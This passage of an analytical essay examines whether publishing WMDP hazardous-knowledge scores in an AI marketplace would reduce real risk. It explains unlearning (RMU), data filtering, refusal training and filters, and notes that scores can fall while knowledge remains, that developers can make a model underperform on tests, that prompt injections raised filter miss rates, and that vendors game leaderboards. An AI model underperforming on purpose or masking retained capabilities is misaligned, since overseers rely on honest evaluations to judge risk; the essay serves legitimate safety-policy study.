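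A comparison still won't show whether a difference is worth paying for. Someone who sees 0.84 beside 0.78 knows which is higher, but not whether the gap is trivial or alarming. Someone who sees only 0.84 knows even less. Random guessing gets 0.25 on WMDP, so the model is this far from guessing to a perfect score:

(0.84 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.79

Adding a range like Hsee's would probably help, such as a note that models in the catalogue score from 0.40 (least knowledge) to 0.90 (most). The customer could then tell that 0.84 is high for a model, but not how much danger it adds, which researchers can't quantify either. A price of $3 or a delay of two seconds needs no such explanation, so cost and speed have an advantage before the customer has thought about what matters.

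Hibbard and Peters (2003), in *Supporting Informed Consumer Health Care Decisions*, found the same problem in health care, where people understand costs much more easily than measures of quality. They describe laboratory experiments on choosing between health plans, which Hibbard and colleagues published in 2002. In one, people who saw stars for each plan's performance were more likely to choose the better plan than people whose display had no such cues. The better plan was also the most expensive, so the stars made people more willing to pay for quality. In another, ordering the plans by performance within each price band had a similar effect.

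These results are encouraging for the use of hazard scores, but people choosing a health plan were choosing for themselves, while a hazard score is about danger to others. That difference also limits how far another experiment described by Hibbard and Peters applies here. People understood health plan ratings better, and gave them more weight, when the introduction urged them to protect themselves from problems instead of to get the best quality. A marketplace can't honestly tell retailers that a low WMDP score will protect them. It could write "protect others", but that might not work as well.

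A clear display of the score might still persuade some product teams to consider weapons knowledge, at least when the safer model costs about the same. Hibbard and Peters argue that people facing a complicated and unfamiliar choice often have no settled view of what matters to them, and form one from the information in front of them. Few product teams have deliberately decided that they don't care about weapons knowledge. I expect a larger effect on compliance officers and public buyers, who already have a reason to look at the score.

 

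### The reader who wants the most dangerous model

A few readers might be looking for the most hazardous model. Someone planning an attack could sort the models by WMDP score and start with the highest, without running a test or knowing much about AI. A successful attack could do so much damage that giving such a person even a little help is a serious objection to publishing the ranking.

The usual reply is that general rankings already put models in nearly the same order, since hazard scores closely follow general ability. An attacker choosing among Birch, Rowan, Willow and Cedar by quality index alone would pick Birch, which also has the highest WMDP score of the four. The test is also public, so a reasonably skilled attacker could run it on any model they can access.

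The reply is weaker where the quality and WMDP rankings differ. A WMDP ranking would help the attacker avoid Cedar, which is second on quality but scores lowest on weapons knowledge. The attacker could also use it to find a small downloadable model with an unexpectedly high score, and run that model in private with no filter. The ranking is much less useful near the top. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, for example, are almost level in biology, so it hardly matters to an attacker which ranks higher.

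An attacker also needs a model that will answer. Larch scores 0.88 on WMDP, but it answers only 0.3% of harmful requests. The attack success rate, which Foundry displays more prominently, is probably more useful to an attacker than the WMDP score, and the two together are more useful than either alone because they show which high-scoring models have weak safeguards. Honest customers need both columns to tell a well-guarded model from a badly guarded one. An attacker could get a rough estimate of the attack success rate by sending each model a few dozen requests, so hiding it would delay them by perhaps an afternoon.

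## How can a vendor lower the score, and does the hazard fall with it?

A vendor can lower a hazardous-knowledge score by keeping the knowledge out of the model, by trying to remove it after training, or by stopping the model from showing it. Any of these can sharply lower a WMDP score, but their effects on the hazard differ much more, especially when anyone can download the weights.

### Leaving hazardous texts out of the training data

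With data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the training data before training the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed public tests of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, varying only the data filtering.

The filter used a list of 6,178 biological terms that another language model had extracted from scientific papers, including the sources of WMDP's biology questions. The strong version of the filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the weak version instead passed the flagged documents to a small classifier trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to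 the computation needed for training.

| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, with four options | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that are easy to guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other questions, with four options | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Questions asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

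A marketplace would show the top row, where the strong filter lowers the score by about 13 points. The filtered model still scores above the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because many WMDP questions give the answer away. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option would score 46%, which is better than the filtered model. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options.

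For the bottom row, the researchers hid the options and compared the probability the model gave each of the four answers on its own. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance. So a displayed score of 0.40, like that of the invented model Cedar, could come from a model that has learned almost none of the material but is good at multiple-choice tests.

The filter did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. These results are less reassuring for a vaccine laboratory, because O'Brien and colleagues left out virology when they checked separately for damage to harmless biology. They used high-school and college questions, and excluded virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. In one check, the filter's list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous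 papers, but about 42% of everything it flagged was harmless.

The hazard probably fell along with the score. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Their scores also stayed low after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which matters to customers who adapt a downloaded model to their own work. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, though they think an attacker may struggle to find good enough text to train on.

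Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned. They point out that the model may add little danger in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool without it.

The experiment's models were also far weaker than those a customer would consider. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas Grok 4.6 scores 90%. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted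 subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

The filter's terms came partly from the papers behind the test, so the filter should work especially well on WMDP. The score could therefore fall further than the model's knowledge of dangerous biology in general.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered model false information about biological threats, but this failed. The false documents often raised the model's score, perhaps because they made it familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

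### Which developers filter their data?

By August 2025, when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of the companies explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that such companies are "incredibly secretive".

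OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its downloadable model, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted by Fortune. Yet gpt-oss-120b still scores about 86% on WMDP's biology questions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have scored without the filter. OpenAI may have removed only the most dangerous texts, which WMDP deliberately doesn't cover. In that case the filter could have reduced the hazard without lowering the score much. So a customer can't assume that a high WMDP score means the vendor did no filtering.

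Anthropic has published an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what remained. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. If that means that the part of the score above chance shrank by a third, a model that scored 0.85 on a test with four options would drop to:

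0.25 + (0.85 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.65

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 46% of the score above chance when the options were visible.

Some developers haven't started on this kind of filtering. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and "not safe for work" content from Beam's training data, but has put off filtering for particular harms until future models.

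A vendor that sells to biologists has good reason to hesitate before filtering, because it removes the knowledge for every user. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model on the missing material. This would cost the developer fairly little but would still be expensive for an attacker.

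*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run. Training concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a known part of the weights, which the developer can delete from one copy. The researchers tested it by removing Spanish, or the biology in Wikipedia, from models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Anthropic is working on a method called GRAM with a similar purpose but has not applied it to any Claude model. Anthropic warns that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

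If these methods work at full size, the public and vetted versions would have different weights and should get different WMDP scores, unlike Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so the vendor doesn't have to pay for another full training run. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with WMDP. They first called it Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), then simplified it and renamed it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

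A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU is designed to scramble the activations for hazardous text and preserve them for all other text.

The developer first makes a frozen copy of the model and picks a random direction, u, with a length of 1. The developer then runs hazardous text, such as the scientific papers behind WMDP's biology questions, through the other copy and adjusts its weights so that the activations at one chosen layer move towards a large multiple of u. Training alternates between this text and Wikipedia articles, and on the articles it keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy.

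Training does both by minimising a single total:

forget loss = average of ‖new(t) − c × u‖² over the tokens of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖² over the tokens of the ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here new(t) and old(t) are the activations for token t in the changing and unchanged copies, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list. The developer chooses c, which sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α, which sets how much weight to give to protecting ordinary text.

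For the small open model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used 6.5 for c and 1,200 for α. Suppose that a layer had just two activations per token instead of thousands, that u was (0.6, 0.8), and that a hazardous token had the activations (1, 2). The target would be 6.5 × u, or (3.9, 5.2), so this token's forget loss would start at:

(1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 18.65

Moving both activations of an ordinary token by only 0.1 would add even more to the total:

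1,200 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 24

Training therefore favours changes to the weights that disrupt hazardous text and barely affect ordinary text.

CUT pushed the activations in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice. Li and colleagues later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the method worked by making the activations so large that later layers could not process them properly.

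| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Mixtral 8x7B before | Mixtral 8x7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 74.8% | 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 34.3% |
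| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |

The biology and cybersecurity scores fell most of the way to the level of random guessing. The chemistry score hardly changed because Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry. They weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. In a column that averages the three subjects equally, as Foundry's seems to, Zephyr-7B's score would drop from 0.51 to 0.35, and a customer couldn't tell that its chemistry knowledge was intact.

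The overall MMLU score fell by only about a point, but scores in introductory virology and computer security fell much more. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B did little better than chance in virology. Such losses barely show in a broad average. If all 57 subjects count equally, losing 26.5 points in one lowers the average by less than half a point. A marketplace's quality index could hide the loss in the same way, so a hospital might buy an unlearned model without realising that the model had lost ordinary medical knowledge.

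The choice of ordinary text explains part of the damage, because Wikipedia articles on general subjects don't help the model distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text too close to the hazardous material can restore some of the hazardous knowledge.

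Other methods did worse. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but the model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00. A model can lose points on WMDP just because it has stopped working properly.

The lower scores on the private biology questions are some evidence that RMU reduces the hazard. Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It quickly worked on the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 attempts to improve the attack. That result is promising, but two prompts are far too few to show that the method is secure.

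On the project's website, Li and colleagues say that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge completely, whereas refusal training only teaches a model to suppress it. They are more cautious in their paper, where they say that RMU may hide knowledge more than erase it, since it changes only three layers, and that it does not reduce the risks from models with public weights. Pan and Wang found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) that researchers can often recover knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned or is hiding. Developers can also make a model underperform on a test.

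### Erasing knowledge or refusing to use it

In 2026, researchers were still trying to combine the strengths of erasure and refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue that neither is good enough alone. Many erasure methods train a model to give a particular answer less often, but the underlying knowledge is broader than one answer, so some of it survives. The training also doesn't control what the model produces instead, which may be nonsense or a confident falsehood. Refusal gives the user a clear reply and doesn't harm other abilities, but it leaves the knowledge in the model.

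Their own method first alters the model so that it no longer strongly favours any answer to a hazardous question, then makes it refuse when it detects this state. To detect it, they use a quantity called energy. Before producing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, and the energy is:

energy = −T × log(sum of exp(score / T) over all possible tokens)

T is a setting that can be left at 1. If there were only four possible tokens, with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the energy would be −5.05. If all four scored 1, it would be −2.39. The higher energy, −2.39, is supposed to indicate that the model has no answer ready.

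Energy is an imperfect sign of ignorance, however. Scores of 2, −2, −2 and −2 give the four tokens the same probabilities as 5, 1, 1 and 1, because only the differences between scores matter. But their energy is −2.05, which suggests even more ignorance than having no preference. Yang and colleagues report average improvements of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models across three sets of unlearning tests, including WMDP. Those averages combine several goals, so they don't show how much hazardous knowledge was left.

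*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) rejects erasure for subjects where dangerous and useful knowledge share vocabulary and concepts. Its method, Token Inoculation, trains a model further on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. The model learns to associate the marker with hazardous material and to refuse requests for that material. In tests on five models, the method lowered the score on hazardous questions and kept 93% of the original MMLU score.

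That loss isn't obviously smaller than the loss from unlearning, since RMU kept about 98% of the MMLU score for both models in the table above. The two sets of experiments used different models, though, and overall MMLU scores are a poor measure of virology knowledge. The clearer difference is that Token Inoculation deliberately leaves the knowledge in the weights. A customer who saw only a low WMDP score couldn't tell whether the model had never learned the material or had learned it thoroughly and been trained to refuse.

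### Lowering the score without changing the weights

A vendor can also put safeguards around a model without changing its weights. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) turn examples of unwanted material into short written rules, such as one against giving detailed instructions for making hazardous agents. The system checks whether each question resembles the unwanted material and, if so, retrieves the relevant rules. It can apply them through a separate filter or add them to the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model.

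After this treatment, the open model Qwen3-14B refused 96.0% of WMDP's questions on biology, 94.3% on cybersecurity and 95.3% on chemistry, but only 3.3% of MMLU questions. A simpler filter, which asked a language model whether each question fell into a forbidden area, refused 47.0% of the biology questions and 28.4% of MMLU. Pan and Wang's rules are much better targeted, at least on these tests.

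The model still contains the hazardous knowledge. In the system-prompt version, it drafts an answer to every question as if there were no rules, and the system replaces the draft with a refusal whenever a rule applies. Pan and Wang count it as an advantage that the vendor can withdraw a rule at any time.

How much this lowers a WMDP score depends on how the tester handles refusals. Suppose that a model would answer 75% of the biology questions correctly without the rules, and that with them it refuses 96%, regardless of which ones it knows. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is:

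0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

If the tester leaves out the refused questions, the score goes back to about 0.75. The first result is suspicious because a model that guessed every answer would get 0.25. A score far below that usually means the model refused to answer or didn't answer in the expected format.

Refusal training, which does change the weights, can produce a similar gap between the knowledge in a model and the answers it writes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to starting a refusal, 0.07 to writing "B", and 0.01 to each of the other three letters. A tester who reads the written answer will almost always see a refusal and give no credit. Li and colleagues instead compared a model's scores for the four letters and took the highest as its answer. By that rule, this model gets the question right, because B is seven times as likely as any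 other letter.

Testers can use the most probable letter only if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, which they can do with downloadable weights but often not through a vendor's service. Even then, a system prompt can change those probabilities, and a filter can block the question before it reaches the model. Two testers could therefore report very different WMDP results for the same weights without either making a mistake. A published score should come with a note on the scoring rule, any system prompt, and whether filters were on. Foundry's default guardrails, for example, are on for WMDP.

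### When suppression is a good safeguard

Suppression can make a hosted service much safer, even if the model still contains the hazardous knowledge. Customers never get the weights, so all their requests pass through the vendor's safeguards. The vendor can watch for attacks, improve its filters and switch them off for a vetted laboratory.

A good nuclear filter could reduce the hazard without changing the WMDP score, because WMDP has no nuclear questions. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The agency checked the classifier's output on hundreds of invented prompts, so Anthropic didn't have to share users' data.

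A vendor could also lower the score without making the model much safer. A filter that blocks nearly all of WMDP's public questions mostly withholds information that experts were willing to publish. Students and biologists would lose useful answers, and the model might have refused truly dangerous questions even without the filter.

Larch, the invented model with a WMDP score of 0.88, already lets through only 0.3% of harmful requests. If its vendor added a filter that refused 96% of WMDP questions, and the tester marked refusals as wrong, its score would fall to about 0.04. Customers would think it had some of the least hazardous knowledge of any model in the catalogue. But if a thief stole the weights, or the vendor released them, the weights would still contain as much hazardous knowledge as before.

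Larch should get credit for its safeguards through its attack success rate. If the safeguards also lower its knowledge score, they count twice, and a customer can no longer see what hazardous knowledge would remain if they failed. This may not matter much to a company that only uses the hosted service, but it matters a great deal to one that plans to download a model, or to a government department that wants to know what a theft would expose.

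The table gives the likely effect of each method, judging from these experiments. None of them measured attacks in the real world.

| Method | Displayed WMDP score | Hazard through a guarded service | Hazard if the weights are public | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Falls if the filter is broad enough | Falls, unless a user or search tool supplies the missing information | Falls, and is harder to restore than after other methods | Some loss of related science for everyone, unless the vendor also offers a complete version |
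| Unlearning with RMU | Falls close to guessing in the subjects treated | Probably falls | Little lasting reduction | Severe loss in nearby subjects, such as virology and computer security |
| Refusal training | Falls if refusals count as wrong; may stay high if the tester uses the most probable option | Falls as long as the refusals hold | Little lasting reduction | Refusals of some harmless questions |
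| Filters or instructions around the model | Falls if the tester goes through them and they cover WMDP's subjects | Falls if they catch the truly dangerous requests | No reduction | Refusals of some harmless questions, though the vendor can make exceptions for vetted users |

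## Would publishing the score push vendors to lower it?

A vendor that knows how to lower its score still needs a reason to do so. If customers avoid models with high scores, lowering the score brings in sales. If customers ignore the score, the vendor would pay to lower it without gaining sales, and if they take a high score as a sign of a better model, the vendor would lose sales by lowering it.

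### A small model of the incentive

Suppose N customers might buy a model, and each sale earns the vendor a profit of m. A share h of the customers see a high score as a reason to avoid the model, and a cut raises their chance of buying by a. Another share c see a high score as a sign of quality, and the same cut lowers their chance of buying by b. Everyone else ignores the score. Then:

vendor's gain = N × m × (h × a − c × b) − lost quality − cost of the cut

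"Lost quality" is the profit a vendor loses when customers leave because the model has become worse at work they need, such as virology or security testing.

The vendor of Larch, the invented model that scores 0.88 on WMDP, has 50,000 potential customers and earns $4,000 a year from each sale. It could use unlearning to lower the score to 0.48. The work would cost $300,000, and losing 100 biologists and security companies as customers would cost another $400,000. Whether lowering the score would be profitable depends on how customers interpret it.

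| | Most readers see a warning | Most readers see praise |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who avoid a high score (h) | 20% | 10% |
| Rise in their chance of buying (a) | 5 points | 5 points |
| Customers who prefer a high score (c) | 5% | 15% |
| Fall in their chance of buying (b) | 4 points | 4 points |
| Change in number of customers | +400 | −50 |
| Change in profit before costs | +$1.6 million | −$0.2 million |
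| Change in profit after costs | +$0.9 million | −$0.9 million |

The 400 customers in the first column come from:

50,000 × (0.20 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.04) = 400

In the second column, the vendor would lose money even if unlearning were free. It would do better to leave the score at 0.88, or even advertise it. If 20% of customers avoid high scores, lowering the score is no longer profitable once more than about 16% prefer high ones.

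All these numbers are guesses, and the 5-point rise may be generous, since the harm falls mostly on strangers.

The formula also has no term for the hazard. Suppose Larch's vendor could get the same score of 0.48 with a filter that refuses many of WMDP's questions. The filter costs $50,000. The vendor can switch it off for vetted laboratories, so only 25 customers leave, which costs another $100,000. In the first column, the vendor would gain $1.45 million instead of $0.9 million. A vendor that cares only about profit would choose the filter, even if it did little to stop a real attacker.

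### What one vendor has done

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has published WMDP scores for several models in a row, so its model cards show how one vendor treats the score. The site LLM Stats gives Grok 4.1 Thinking a single score of 0.840, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 87% in biology and 84% in both chemistry and cybersecurity. The average of the three is 85%, whether or not it is weighted by the number of questions in each subject.

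Publishing the scores in model cards did not bring them down over the Grok series as a whole. In cybersecurity, Grok 4 scored 79%, Grok 4.1 Thinking 84% and Grok 4.6 about 90%. In biology, the score rose from 87% for Grok 4 to 90% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.1 Thinking in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although it scored slightly lower than Grok 4.5 in biology and chemistry. This is weak evidence about what a marketplace ranking would do, because a ranking is much more prominent than a model card.

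xAI did respond to the results of its hazard tests, by adding filters that screen users' requests for restricted biology and chemistry. On the company's own test requests, the filters missed 3% of those about biology and none of those about chemistry. When the requests included a prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the system into ignoring its instructions, the filters missed 20% and 12%. These filters probably reduce the hazard, but they can't lower the WMDP score, because xAI removes its safeguards before running that test. A marketplace that showed only the knowledge score would give the company no credit for them.

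SpaceXAI comes closest to advertising a low score in the card for Grok 4.6, where it states that the model is below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses. It takes this as a sign that the model would give limited practical help to someone who already has training. A threshold gives a vendor a reason to stay under it, but not to go much lower. The card marks its jailbreak and refusal results "Lower is better" but does not label WMDP this way. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company reviews outside standards every year and uses them to update its benchmarks, including WMDP.

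Neither model card mentions a marketplace ranking as a reason for changing a model. Both come from one company, so they can't show whether another vendor has advertised a low score or used unlearning to improve its ranking.

Vendors also decide when to report. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model went on sale in July 2025 with no system card. The version of the card that xAI later cited is dated 20 August. Customers who chose Grok 4 in its first weeks did not have the company's hazard scores.

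### Tar ratings that fell while smokers' exposure didn't

For four decades, cigarette makers had a published score for which lower was better. In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed them to state how much tar and nicotine their cigarettes produced if they used a standard test and made no health claims. In the test, a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Most health officials then believed that less tar would mean less cancer, so the ratings seemed likely to help smokers choose.

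The average tar rating of cigarettes sold in the United States fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001). But smokers kept inhaling about as much tar as before.

Much of the difference came from tiny holes in the paper around the filter. The machine left the holes open, so air came in and diluted the smoke, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Smokers were also addicted to nicotine, so they took bigger and faster puffs to get their usual dose. The smoke contained tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who got the usual nicotine also got the usual tar. When researchers tested smokers' blood for signs of nicotine, the results had little or no relation to the brand's rating.

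The manufacturers did this on purpose. According to the National Cancer Institute, they found that smokers gave up brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that would score low on the machine but deliver much more to a person. In terms of the model above, a real cut greatly reduced quality, while lowering only the machine score barely affected it.

Manufacturers had also looked at filters and chemical treatments that might have removed some of the poisons, but they never sold a cigarette that scientists had shown to be less harmful. They publicly denied that smoking caused disease, so they couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that the others were dangerous. AI vendors have less of this problem, since several already say openly that their models could help someone make a weapon.

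The cigarette ratings may have done more harm than having no ratings. Many smokers switched to "light" brands when they might otherwise have quit. An AI customer could make a similar mistake by choosing a model with a low WMDP score and then deciding that a public chatbot built on it needs no filter.

The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 14 years after it first asked the National Cancer Institute to look into the test. Of the 36 public comments summarised in its Federal Register notice (2008), 27 supported the withdrawal. The four largest American manufacturers opposed it, arguing that consumers needed a single standard test. Three of them suggested adding disclosures or disclaimers, such as "results may vary". The FTC was not convinced that a disclaimer would be enough. It concluded that the ratings were likely to mislead people, and that it was hard to warn the public about numbers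 that advertisements described as "by FTC Method".

A filter built to recognise WMDP's questions would work much like the ventilation holes in a cigarette, because it would lower the score during the test and an attacker could get around it afterwards. The comparison fits ordinary customers less well, since nearly every smoker wanted the nicotine but few chatbot users want help with weapons. Most users wouldn't try to get past the filter, but the score is supposed to reflect the risk from the few who would.

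### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that no database recorded. A surgeon could therefore improve a published death rate by turning away people who were sicker than the data showed.

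Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of patient selection in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by their days in hospital the year before and the cost of that care. After the report cards appeared, the average illness of bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by between 3.7% and 5.3% relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little chance to select because they arrive as emergencies.

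This harmed the sickest patients. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, but not clearly in the other. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and did slightly better. The report cards also seem to have helped some very ill patients reach more suitable hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run.

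Other researchers found that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies counted only patients who had the operation, and so missed anyone a surgeon had refused. Their own conclusion rests on data from two states over a few years, and on the assumption that nothing else changed there at the same time. It fits an earlier survey in which 63% of surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

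An AI vendor could lower its score by making its model useless to virologists. This might reduce the hazard a little, but a vaccine laboratory would lose a tool that it had good reasons to use. A vendor could also keep its most knowledgeable model out of the marketplace's tests. Foundry has benchmark results for only some of the models in its catalogue, so customers might not notice that one was missing.

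### Hospitals that improved

The best evidence that a published score can lead to real improvement comes from Wisconsin. In 2001 a group of employers there published *QualityCounts*, a report that rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly divided the state's other general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a private report on its own performance, and the other group received no report.

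Maternity care varied most, and many hospitals blamed their low ratings on bleeding after delivery. About nine months later, researchers asked the low-rated hospitals what they were doing about it. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) checked the ratings again after two years.

| Hospitals with low maternity ratings | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
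| Working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | About two thirds of 15 | Almost two thirds of 12 |

Some of the eight hospitals in the public report would probably have improved anyway, since a very bad result is often partly bad luck. But that also applies to the other two groups, and most of those hospitals didn't improve. The hospitals that received private reports knew just as much about their own results, so publication seems to have made the difference.

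The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers didn't choose the 24 public hospitals at random, and eight is a small number. One large hospital in the public group got worse, and when the researchers adjusted for hospital size, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount. The public group showed more improvement again only when they left that hospital out.

Some of the improvement could also have been cosmetic. The ratings came from hospitals' own records, and 15% of the public-report hospitals asked how their scores would improve said it would be only by changing how they coded cases. However, hospitals whose maternity ratings rose had been running an average of 5.7 of seven possible improvement programmes, against 2.6 for those whose ratings stayed the same. This suggests that better care accounted for at least part of the rise.

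Patients didn't switch hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues found no significant change in market share, perhaps because most local doctors worked with only one hospital, so a patient who changed hospitals would have had to change doctors too. Yet people who had come across the report talked about it, and two years later they were still better than others at naming the highly rated hospitals. Hospitals with poor ratings had expected damage to their public image, not a loss of patients. The incentive model therefore needs another term:

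vendor's gain = N × m × (h × a − c × b) + reputation − lost quality − cost of the cut

"Reputation" covers what a vendor gains from people who may never buy the model, such as regulators, journalists and possible recruits. In the second column of Larch's table, unlearning would pay if the improvement in the vendor's reputation were worth more than $0.9 million a year. So a score could influence vendors even if it hardly influenced customers.

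A published score can damage a vendor's reputation only if people know who did badly. *QualityCounts* came with the local newspaper, ranked hospitals by performance, and marked the best with a band of colour. Hibbard and colleagues think that wide distribution, an obvious ranking and the prospect of another report were all probably necessary. Foundry's WMDP leaderboard is hard to find and easy to misread, so a vendor with one of the worst scores has little reason to feel embarrassed.

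Vendors would also have to decide which scores to work on. When a group of Wisconsin medical practices published several measures of their care, they could act on only some of them and had to set priorities, according to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund. A vendor on Foundry would probably start with the attack success rate, which determines the main safety ranking.

### Do AI vendors tune their models to rankings?

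Vendors try to improve a published score when the ranking matters enough to them. Chatbot Arena, one of the most closely watched rankings in AI, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private, then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

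Entering several versions and keeping the highest-rated one raises a company's rating even if none is really better, because ratings vary by chance. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. These real entries are better evidence than the paper's simulations, which give inconsistent gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

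Companies can also train on the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena's ranking rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks, so a customer who chose the model for its improved ranking would have got one that was better mainly at Arena's kind of question.

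Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this and accept that there are good reasons to allow some private testing. The organisers promised in a December 2024 policy to show models at consistent rates. But in early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while models from Reka, a small company, never went above 3.3%.

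Picking the luckiest version would help much less on WMDP, because a fixed set of 3,668 questions gives steadier results than people's votes. Suppose that ten versions of a model differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest score would, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean:

0.88 − 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.865

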